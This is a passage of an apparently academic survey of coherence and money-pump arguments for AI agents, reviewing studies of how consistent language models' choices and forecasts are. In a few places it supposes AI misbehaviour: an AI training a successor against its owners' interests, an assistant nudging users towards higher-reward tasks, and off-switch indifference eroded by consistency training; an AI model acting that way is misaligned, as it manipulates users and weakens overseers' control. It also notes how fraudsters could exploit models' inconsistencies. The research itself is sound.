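An agent could wait until it noticed a loop and then repair it, but the repair can create a new loop. The purchasing agent prefers supplier X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and it could break this loop by ranking X above Z instead. If it also ranks a fourth supplier, W, below Z and above X, then after the repair it prefers X to Z, Z to W and W to X.

An agent could check all its preferences for loops if there were few enough options. A hundred suppliers make 4,950 pairs, which a computer can easily search. But if each order can vary in 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million possible orders and about 550 billion pairs. The agent would then need a general method, such as giving each feature a fixed number of points and preferring the order with the higher total. This removes every loop, though the totals may not match what the agent's owner wants.

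Alternatively, the agent could keep its circular preferences and refuse to pay for anything it has previously given up. This would prevent repeated losses around the same cycle. Gustafsson would object that the agent is sometimes choosing against its preferences, but its owner may not mind. The argument for expected utility maximisation must therefore show both that agents will try to avoid losses and that consistent preferences are a better solution than a spending limit or a rule against buying things back. *AI prediction case study 5* makes the related criticism of Omohundro that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro himself accepts that real agents can only be approximately rational.

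An agent may also see a disadvantage in becoming consistent. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training a successor. To make the successor consistent, the system must leave out at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C, which the original system regards as paying for something worse. The original system therefore has a reason not to make the successor consistent, if it cares about the outcomes themselves and not just about its own part in them.

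### The cost of computing consistent choices

An agent with a utility function may still be unable to maximise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Camara (2022) about which utility functions allow an agent to make choices that satisfy the axioms in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Some simple utility functions allow this, but a large class of others do not. An agent with one of these others can either try to get close to the maximum and sometimes violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms but give up on even approximately maximising its original utility function.

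For example, suppose the purchasing agent must decide which of 40 items to buy. If the value of each item doesn't depend on the others, it can make 40 separate decisions. But a printer is useless without ink, and if many items affect each other's value in this way, the agent may have to compare more than a trillion combinations. It could instead treat each item's value as independent of the others. Its choices would then be consistent, but it might buy the printer without the ink. A less consistent agent that used rules of thumb about which items belong together could serve its owner better.

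Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources. Bales agrees that computation takes resources but doesn't think this settles the question. An agent can simplify its picture of the world to make the calculation manageable, though it then misses some details. It can also approximate expected utility maximisation, perhaps only in common situations or where someone is likely to exploit it. Yudkowsky also thinks perfect consistency would take too many resources, so the disagreement is mainly about how close capable agents will come to it.

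### How strong is the pressure?

Bales suggests replacing the original argument with the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI agents towards expected utility maximisation. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similar view. She argues that an agent and its makers may each have reason to correct the agent's inconsistencies, and that consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones.

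AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that an entity may face no pressure to maximise expected utility if it has no preferences that its choices could thwart. But the article suggests that its makers could still have a reason to change it. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Whatever the system wants, you and it together could have done better.

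Grace says we don't know how strong these pressures are. People still make the Allais choices, so hundreds of thousands of years of these pressures have not made humans consistent. She adds that this may tell us little about AI, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans far longer to develop.

Competition might also protect inconsistent agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets can do this. One possible way is by lowering fees. In the two-payment example, the dealer earns $10 on each swap. If other dealers could offer the same swaps, they would undercut each other until the fee barely covered their costs. The agent would still change its mind at time 1, but it would pay less. Competition wouldn't help if one dealer controls the market, or if the agent wastes time or energy instead of paying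 a fee.

Researchers could test whether losses push agents towards consistency by comparing inconsistencies that caused an agent losses during training with similar ones that didn't. Finding that newer AI systems are more consistent would not be enough, since they may simply reason better. If the inconsistencies that caused losses disappeared faster, the losses would be the likely reason. Researchers could then test the agent in an unfamiliar market. Going by the example of Omohundro's bird, training will probably leave flaws there, whereas an agent that had searched for its own vulnerabilities should have fewer.

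To study self-modification, researchers could give an agent a record of its losses and let it edit its own rules. It might make its preferences consistent, or it might just set itself a spending limit. Researchers could also test Yudkowsky's claim by trying to predict a highly optimised agent's costly inconsistencies before running it. But they would have to decide beforehand what counts as sufficiently optimised, because otherwise a defender of the claim could say that any agent that failed was not optimised enough.

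### Why the outcomes must be specified

Bales thinks that even if the argument showed that an agent would behave as if it maximised expected utility, we could not predict anything about what the agent would do from this alone. He imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. These trades look like a cycle, but the agent may have spent its three pennies on exactly what it most wanted at each time: a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3.

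The same trick works for any behaviour if outcomes can be whole histories. For any history h, let

U(h) = 1 if every action the agent takes in h is the one it would choose at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent's actual behaviour then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a utility maximiser in this sense. This is a version of Buchak's point about describing outcomes too finely.

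Grace replies that an agent's behaviour can look consistent even when its preferences are not. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes it upgraded to get. It might have wanted this exact series of transactions, but if it wants only a good membership and more money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. Grace also points out that a theory can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She thinks that as agents become more consistent, they will usually end up with less wasteful versions of the goals they already had, rather than a desire for one particular history.

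Further choices could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose we offer the fruit trader a single choice between keeping its apple and committing to all three swaps for three pennies. If it wants different fruit at different times, it should commit. If it accepted the swaps only because it has circular preferences about fruit, it should keep the apple and the pennies. This test works only if its preferences stay the same when the offers come as a package.

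To get useful predictions, we therefore have to limit which utility functions an agent could plausibly have. Bales suggests looking at how developers train current systems, or arguing that capable agents will tend to have fairly simple utility functions. If an agent gets one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, at any time or place, it may well seek resources and try to survive so that it can win more games. But that prediction depends on the agent's goal as well as on expected utility theory. The original argument seemed attractive because it appeared to give predictions about advanced AI without any assumptions about its goals.

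### Several models instead of one

Once we know enough about an agent's goals to make predictions, the expected utility model may add little. Bales asks whether it might be more useful to study what goals AI agents will have and how competently they will pursue them. He still recommends using the model, but alongside less formal accounts of goals, game theory for interactions between agents, and predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science. He expects each to be incomplete and possibly misleading, so none should be our only guide.

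Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as reasoning from how a system is built and trained, from what is likely to succeed in a market or under natural selection, or from what an agent has the resources to compute. The purchasing agent's training might show where its circular preferences come from, and economics might show whether suppliers would profit from exploiting them. An analysis of the computation required could help the agent's owner choose between a full repair and a spending limit.

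If advanced agents don't have to maximise expected utility, developers also have more freedom in what they build. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are interested in AI systems that behave like tools, with consistent preferences within each task but no preference about which task they are given. A separate reward for each task is not enough. If an assistant gets 10 points for ordering stationery and 3 for negotiating a contract, and tries to maximise its total, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for stationery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose preferential gaps between schedules of tasks, much like Thornley's gaps between games of different lengths, so that the assistant would try to do each task well but would not favour one schedule over another. They say it is still unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

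## Whether language models have preferences that can be exploited

Even if losses push AI agents towards consistency, the way language models work may limit how consistent they can become. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of training data or computing power will make a language model an expected utility maximiser, because it chooses by predicting words.

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Under greedy selection it outputs the most probable word, and under sampling it draws a word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose we ask a model to choose between each pair of the actions A, B and C. Goldstein assumes that the probabilities of its answers all reflect one probability distribution over rankings of the three actions, such as this one.

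| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

A comes above B in the first and third rankings, which have a combined probability of 60%, so a greedy model chooses A over B. The rankings that put B above C also total 60%, as do those that put C above A, so it chooses B over C and C over A. If it will pay a small fee for each swap, a dealer can charge it repeatedly for trading round the cycle. The model's choices form a cycle in the same way as the company board's majority votes, with the rankings as the voters.

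Sampling makes cycles easier to produce, because the model can follow one ranking in one answer and another in the next. Whether the model loses then depends on chance. Suppose a model usually ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the worse option 10% of the time. A dealer trying to lead it from A to C, then to B and back to A has about an 8% chance of succeeding on the first attempt (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9). A dealer who can repeat refused offers for free will almost certainly succeed eventually.

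Goldstein's argument requires the model to be quite uncertain, because if a single ranking had more than half the probability, a greedy model would follow it in every choice and never form a cycle. He thinks such certainty is unlikely because people disagree in the text the model learns from, and training penalises extreme predictions. This reasoning seems less convincing for models that developers train further by rewarding good answers, since the reward no longer depends on predicting what people write. Goldstein considers this further training irrelevant because the model still chooses words by their probability, but the training can change how the probability is spread, which his argument depends on.

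He also considers whether a model might have consistent beliefs and desires that its answers don't reveal. He replies that these would not guide its actions as beliefs and desires normally do. Such hidden beliefs and desires would make no difference to a dealer, because only the model's answers determine which trades it accepts.

The most promising reply is that a model's earlier answers in a conversation are part of the text it reads, so after choosing A over B and B over C, it can stick to A over C. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice. His result therefore applies mainly to a model that answers each question in a separate session. He suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI system, and that keeping conversations short might keep it exploitable. Anyone who wanted to defraud a model's owner could use the same weakness.

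### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested how consistent models' choices are. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, giving only each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the scores behind each answer directly. For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated the probability of each answer by asking the same question many times.

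They also proved a result that bears on Goldstein's argument. A language model gives each possible answer a score u and converts the scores into probabilities. When only A and B are possible answers, the rule is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ)),

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Economists use the same formula for a person who values each option at a fixed amount plus random noise. The probability of A is above one half exactly when A has the higher score. If a model gave each option the same score in every question, its greedy choices could therefore never form a cycle, however uncertain it was. Goldstein's 60% cycle requires the scores to change from one pair to the next. Only testing can show how often that happens.

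Buchanan and Foster tested this with chains of three portfolios. When a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, they checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. The table shows five of the twelve models, and a perfect score in each column is 1.

| Model | Chains without a cycle | Treats identical options alike | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
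| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 for transitivity. The exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, formed a cycle in about one chain in seven. All twelve models always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk.

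The scores in the other two columns are much worse. When the two portfolios were identical, many models almost always chose the same letter, and most of the open-weight models favoured whichever option came first. In the last test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. This should not affect the choice between the original two, but it often changed the odds of choosing one over the other. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 15.

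The good results for transitivity also depend on a correction. Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, with the portfolios in opposite positions, and combined the answers to cancel out any preference for a position. A dealer who writes the offers has no reason to make this correction.

### Making money from how an offer is presented

Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring a position is harmless when the options are identical but can do harm when they are only close in value. Suppose the purchasing agent values order A at $103 and order B at $100, but adds $10 to whichever it reads first. It holds A. A dealer lists B first and offers it in exchange for A and $2. The agent compares $110 minus $2 with $103 and accepts. The dealer then lists A first and offers it in exchange for B and another $2. The agent compares $113 minus $2 with $100 and accepts again. It now has order A back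 but has lost $4.

The agent's underlying ranking always puts A $3 above B, so it contains no cycle or preference reversal. The dealer only needs to know that the agent favours the first option.

A worse third option can have the same effect. Suppose position has no effect, but adding order C, which is worse than both A and B, makes B seem $10 more valuable. When C is on the list, the agent pays $2 to swap A for B. When the dealer removes C, the agent pays $2 to swap back, because A is again worth $3 more than B.

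Such schemes work only when the options are nearly equal in value. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences was not. The owner could also protect the agent by showing it each pair in both orders, without a third option, and allowing a swap only if the agent gives the same answer both times. In the example, the agent would then keep A.

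Models can also disagree with one another about risk. Buchanan and Foster estimated how strongly each model dislikes it by fitting the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β ranged from about 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose one portfolio offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another offers 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The formula gives them values of 4.6 and 8.8 for Qwen, but 3.6 and 0.1 for Ministral. A company that let both models trade could lose money between them, as the company with two differently informed purchasing agents did.

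### Small improvements that lower an option's rank

Portfolios that differ in only two numbers are unusually easy to compare. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a wider range of choices in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements about the world, such as "A human is happy for ten minutes", and had a model write three better and three worse versions of each. After several checks, they kept 100 of the resulting seven-step ladders. They then had models choose between each step and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, reversing the order of the two options in half the trials.

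A model that prefers one step of a person's happiness to saving an alligator's life should also prefer any higher step to saving the alligator. But according to an online summary of *Incoherent Values?*, one model, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, became less likely to choose the person's happiness when it rose from step 3 to step 4, and again from step 6 to step 7. If such a drop makes a model prefer step 3 to saving the alligator, but saving the alligator to step 4, while it also prefers step 4 to step 3, its preferences form a cycle.

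When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared the steps with outside alternatives, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never fell. Results ranged from 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, to 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The further-trained version of GLM-4.5 reached 79.5% without reasoning, which fits the idea that further training makes the assumptions behind Goldstein's argument less realistic. However, Ajayi and colleagues read the text-prediction version's probabilities directly instead of counting its choices, so even a tiny fall counted against it.

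A drop in the choice rate from one step to the next doesn't necessarily allow a money pump. If a model chooses step 4 over the alligator 80% of the time and step 5 only 75% of the time, the sequence fails the test, but the model still usually chooses either step over the alligator. Most sequences came close to a steady rise. But a model that always chose the ladder option would pass even if it didn't distinguish between the steps, and the average choice rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat. The 59.5% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the models' preferences a dealer could exploit.

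Some of the falls may also reflect preferential gaps. A model that cannot rank ten minutes of happiness against an alligator's life, but has to choose one, may choose differently for steps 3 and 4 without having a cyclic preference. It could still avoid a sure loss within a single session by following Thornley's rule.

### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Ajayi and colleagues took their statements from Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who reached a more favourable verdict in 2025. They found that models' choices fitted a utility function, were largely transitive, and became more consistent as models grew larger. Ajayi and colleagues reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new options. They also found that GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning.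 They acknowledge that this is limited evidence against an effect of size, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study counts failures. Each ladder has six upward moves, and a sequence counts as failed after a single fall. If every move had an independent 8% chance of a fall, about 40% of sequences would fail, roughly as many as Ajayi and colleagues found. Buchanan and Foster checked one comparison at a time, after cancelling out the effect of position. A model that makes occasional errors could therefore do well in their test and still fail many of the ladder sequences.

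*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), by Tak and colleagues, tests all four axioms of expected utility theory, which is more demanding than looking for cyclic preferences. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, but fewer when models did more reasoning. Tak and colleagues also found ambiguity aversion, so Elga and Gustafsson's money pump could in principle work on such models if the pump's other assumptions held.

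Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models on the ladders. The smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano, rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, higher than the 41.3% that the full-sized GPT-5.4 scored without reasoning. But GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

In all these tests, models answer questions instead of acting as a purchasing agent would. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, point out that researchers usually check whether such results hold when the wording or the order of options changes, but not when the surrounding task changes. Single-letter answers also cannot show how losses build up over long interactions.

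### Measuring what a dealer could take

Andrews describes measures of how much cycles could cost, which a count of cycles doesn't show. One is the money pump index, which economists calculate from purchases at different prices.

Suppose the purchasing agent buys coffee and tea for an office. On Monday coffee costs $2 a packet and tea $1, and the agent buys four packets of coffee and one of tea for $9. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys one packet of coffee and four of tea, again for $9. Each day it could have bought the other day's basket for $6. A trader could buy each basket on the day it costs $6 and sell it to the agent for $9. The trader would make $6 of the $18 the agent spends, so the index is one third. This assumes that the agent wants the same things on both days and isn't simply buying for variety.

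Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early model, shopping problems of this kind and used a related measure of consistency. The score is 1 if the choices never conflict, and would be about 0.67 in the example, because the rejected basket cost two thirds of what the agent spent. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, higher than people in comparable experiments. But the problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so its choices had few chances to conflict.

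For probabilities, Andrews measures the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. Suppose the model assigns the probability pᵢ to event i. A bettor stakes bᵢ on that event, where a negative stake is a bet against it. The guaranteed profit per unit staked is

L = max over all stakes of [min over all outcomes of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where 1ᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stakes whose worst possible result is best. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that L is zero exactly when some consistent set of probabilities matches all the forecasts.

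Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to a dry day. A bookmaker sells it one ticket that pays $0.50 if it rains and another that pays $0.50 if it stays dry, each for $0.30, the price implied by the model's probabilities. The model pays $0.60 and gets $0.50 back whatever the weather, so it loses $0.10 on total stakes of $1. No other pair of stakes with the same total guarantees the bookmaker more. The $0.10 profit also matches the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent, which is to lower each by 10 percentage points to 50%.

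Goldstein's argument also applies to probabilities. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model has three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Model's confidence in the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

A greedy model picks the most probable answer in each column, so it gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for either. If it buys a $100 bet on A and another on B at these prices, and sells a $100 bet on either, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person who averaged the hypotheses would give 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

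### Fifteen models forecasting share prices

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied this measure to 15 models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They showed each model a company's previous 60 daily share returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. The four basic ranges combine into 14 events, and the models assessed each event in a separate session.

In one case, GPT-OSS-120B assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. Betting a third of a unit on each range and a third against the combination guarantees a profit of about 0.011 units. On average, the guaranteed profit against this model was about 0.002 per unit staked, or $2 on stakes of $1,000, which made it the most consistent of the fifteen models. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent, at 0.199, which is about as bad as assigning 70% to an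 event and 70% to its opposite. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold by adding irrelevant remarks, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Relevant information did not always help. Showing how often past returns had fallen in each range made GPT-OSS-120B more consistent, but adding the company's name and a news headline made it less consistent.

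GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so randomness was not the main cause. When it assessed all 14 events together, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. This drop supports Goldstein's suggestion that a model can be consistent within one conversation even if it isn't across several. Rabinowicz's account would also predict the drop, since he blames exploitation on deciding issues one by one.

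Inconsistencies can also arise over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares a model's present forecast with the average of the forecasts it will give after some piece of news, weighted by the probability it assigns to each version of the news. If the largest difference for any event is D, someone can guarantee a profit of D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. Suppose a model now gives rain a 50% chance, but the average of its later forecasts will be 75%. Then D is 0.25, and the model could lose a fifth of its wealth. The bookmaker exploited the same weakness in the person who expected a brainwashing.

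### Inconsistent probabilities and inconsistent preferences

An agent can lose money on bets without having flawed preferences. A model that gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to dry weather may have sound preferences about money and lose only because its forecasts contradict each other. The dean's candidate, by contrast, knows exactly what each contract offers, so the loss can only come from the candidate's cyclic preferences. Correcting inconsistent forecasts would not remove a cycle from an agent's preferences, or vice versa.

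The betting measures also assume that a model would bet at the probabilities it gives. Andrews and Sarkar call the profits they calculate a measure of inconsistency, since nobody could trade on the forecasts. They also note that a model's answers may not reflect what it believes in any deeper sense. A model that gave 60% to both events might notice that the two tickets together were a bad deal and refuse to buy them.

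In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues try to separate a model's beliefs from its preferences. They ask the model how likely different outcomes are and what it would choose, then infer the costs that best explain its choices given those probabilities. Andrews reports that earlier work by Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. A loss calculated from a model's forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to what it would lose as an agent.

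Andrews also cites *Dutch books and money pumps* (2025), in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observe that both kinds of flaw make language models directly exploitable. They propose correcting a model's answers after it produces them.

### Training models to be consistent

Developers could instead train the inconsistencies away. Andrews suggests giving a model many artificial choices, measuring how far its answers conflict, and penalising it for the conflicts. This requires no human judgments or correct answers, because the bettor's guaranteed profit depends only on the forecasts and how the events are related. If the penalty fell to zero, some consistent set of probabilities would fit all the forecasts tested. Similar penalties exist for preferences. But Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals or very inaccurate beliefs.

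Training for other goals can also improve consistency. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting accurately and found that its forecasts also became harder to bet against. This gives some support to Grace's view that ordinary pressure to perform well makes agents more consistent, though the pressure here was to forecast accurately, not to avoid being exploited.

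Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose portfolios according to their formula, with a β they had picked. They adjusted the model until the difference between two options' scores was close to a fixed multiple of the difference between their values. On new choices, a version trained to be almost indifferent to risk formed no cycles, and adding a worse third option affected it slightly less than it had affected the original model. A version trained to be more risk-averse also matched its target closely, but it formed cycles in 5 of 120 chains, and a third option affected it more than it had the original model.

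Both versions still choose words by their probability, yet their scores closely follow an expected utility formula. This counts against Goldstein's claim that nothing like a language model could become an expected utility maximiser, at least for choices as simple as these.

Penalties for inconsistency could also remove preferences that a developer wants to keep. Thornley's proposal for the off switch relies on an agent that does not rank a short run against a long one, and a penalty based on all four axioms would push the agent towards ranking them. Andrews recommends weaker axioms where full expected utility would be too demanding, such as when ambiguity aversion should be allowed. A developer who wanted Thornley's kind of agent could likewise drop the completeness axiom and penalise only choices that lead to a guaranteed loss.

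## How language-model agents behave over many steps

Single-choice tests can show that a model's preferences form a cycle, but not whether the model would look ahead, keep to a plan or give in when offers arrive one after another. Testing that requires a situation in which different ways of choosing lead to different actions, such as the two-payment example. Suppose an agent starts with the $100 and knows from the beginning that it can swap it for the $150 and back again, paying $10 each time.

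| Agent | No lock on offer | $10 lock on offer | New session at time 1, holding the $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic or naive | swaps twice | swaps twice, buys no lock | swaps back |
| Sophisticated | refuses the first swap | swaps once and buys the lock | swaps back |
| Resolute | swaps once | swaps once, buys no lock | swaps back |
| Exponential discounter (γ = 0.9) | swaps once | swaps once, buys no lock | keeps the $150 |

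In the last column, the new session has no record of any plan. Without that column, we couldn't tell a resolute agent from one whose preferences never reverse. We need another test to tell myopic agents from naive ones, such as a trade that loses money unless a second trade follows it. A naive agent that likes the final result accepts the first trade, while a myopic agent refuses it.

Experiments on language models have mostly covered parts of this, often in tasks where nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

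### How far ahead models look

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to infer both what models value and how they plan. Three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one game, the players contribute to a shared fund. In another, they risk losing money if their contributions fall short of a threshold, and in the third, they draw on a resource that can collapse. The prompt stated which rule the partner followed.

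Abels and colleagues describe the probability that a model chooses action a as

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε/n,

where n is the number of available actions, ε is the chance of picking one at random and ω is the chance of looking only one step ahead. In p_one, only the immediate effect of an action counts, as for a myopic agent. In p_full, later rounds count too, reduced by a constant discount factor δ. Both probabilities are higher for more valuable actions, and a number β, the precision, determines how much higher. Both also allow for a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.

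Suppose action X pays 3 tokens now, while Y pays 1 now and 4 in the next round. A one-step planner takes X. An agent that looks ahead prefers Y if 1 + 4δ is more than 3, so δ must be above 0.5. If a model chooses Y 70% of the time, it may be looking only one step ahead in 30% of its decisions. Or it may always look ahead but choose imprecisely, with a β of about 0.42 per token. Changing the amounts can separate these explanations. If Y paid 40 tokens in the next round, the imprecise agent would almost always choose it, while the agent that sometimes looks only one step ahead would still take X 30% of the time.

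Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game with varied payoffs and lengths, and ran 100 of them ten times for each model and set of instructions. They fitted the formula to some of the scenarios and used it to predict the models' choices in the rest. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a simpler version in which the agent always plans to the last round and almost always picks the best action. But the simpler version leaves out one-step planning, discounting, randomness and repetition all at once, so the comparison doesn't show that short foresight mattered. They also acknowledge that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from errors in decision-making.

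The formula also cannot represent sophisticated choice. Its forward-looking part assumes that the agent will make the best choice in every later round, even though the agent sometimes looks only one step ahead or picks at random. The agent is naive in that respect, because it may plan to wait for a larger payment, then look only one step ahead in the next round and take a smaller one.

Short foresight cannot be the whole explanation. In separate one-off choices, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and someone else's, but in the games they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. They took more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan. A dealer who relied on single-choice tests could therefore misjudge which trades a model would accept. Watching the model trade would probably help more, since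 the formula fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly.

### Committing to a long plan

An agent that cannot see its whole situation has to decide how far ahead to plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies. A cautious agent relies only on facts it has been told or has observed, so its plans stop at the next unexplored room. A bold agent guesses the missing facts, plans all the way to its goal and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

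Huang and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on 100 problems in which the agent must find a coin among nine rooms without knowing how they connect. They also tested them on a household task with five rooms and 15 movable objects. In some tests the model wrote the plan itself, and in others it wrote a formal description of the problem for a conventional planning program to solve.

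Both policies solved similar numbers of problems. In the coin task, bold agents that received statistics, such as that one room lies east of another in 86% of floor plans, needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than cautious agents but made many more failed attempts. Without the statistics, bold agents saved few calls and still made more failed attempts. An exception occurred in the household task, where bold agents made fewer failed attempts when the models wrote formal descriptions.

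Whether the bold policy is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. If it saves four calls at $1 each but causes three extra failures, it is worthwhile only when a failure costs less than about $1.33. A wrong click on a website might cost less than that, but a non-refundable order placed by a purchasing agent would usually cost far more. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend the cautious policy where failures are expensive or irreversible.

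The losses in these tasks came from wrong guesses about the world, since the goal never changed and the agent had no incentive to abandon it. When the models wrote formal descriptions, they treated the statistics almost as facts. This is risky even when the statistics are accurate, because a plan that relies on five independent facts, each 86% likely, has only a 47% chance of working. Huang and colleagues did not test false statistics, but their results suggest an adversary could mislead such an agent by supplying them.

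One compromise tested was for the agent to start boldly and become cautious after a set number of failures. When the models wrote their own plans, this reduced failed attempts while using almost as few calls as the bold policy. It was less reliable with formal descriptions. DeepSeek-Flash failed more often under the compromise than under either pure policy, mainly because it made errors tracking which room it was in.

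### Committing early

A model can also settle on an approach too soon. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information. It was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23, so getting the same answer on a repeat run would often have been falsely reassuring.

Mehta and Datta then added an instruction at step 3 telling the model to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. For comparison, they ran the same agent with no added instruction and with neutral text of equal length. They measured variation in the number of steps as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

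| Text added at step 3 | Variation in number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text and by 15% compared with the unmodified agent, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There was no evidence that the instruction improved accuracy. Mehta and Datta advise against using it generally because it could strengthen a wrong interpretation.

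The model's internal activations at step 4 were more alike across runs on questions where it later behaved more consistently, but much of this was because the runs had retrieved the same text. The similarity was about as high on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it usually got right. Similar activations can therefore be a sign that an agent has settled on an approach, but not that it has settled too soon.

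The experiment shows that an instruction can make a model's behaviour somewhat more regular. It did not test resolute choice, in which an agent refuses an option it would now prefer, because Llama had no competing preference to resist. It therefore leaves open whether the model would turn down the dealer's second swap.

### Waiting for a larger reward

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tempted agents by adapting the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The agents could claim one marshmallow at any of 20 steps, which ended the task, or get two by waiting until the end. The experiment covered 84,540 runs of eight models, most of them small or now old, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

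The pressure came mainly from the prompt, which could assign the agent the role of a child, an adult or an older person and describe it as craving marshmallows, liking them or feeling neutral about them. Some agents also saw what other agents were doing, and some had to question themselves before each choice.

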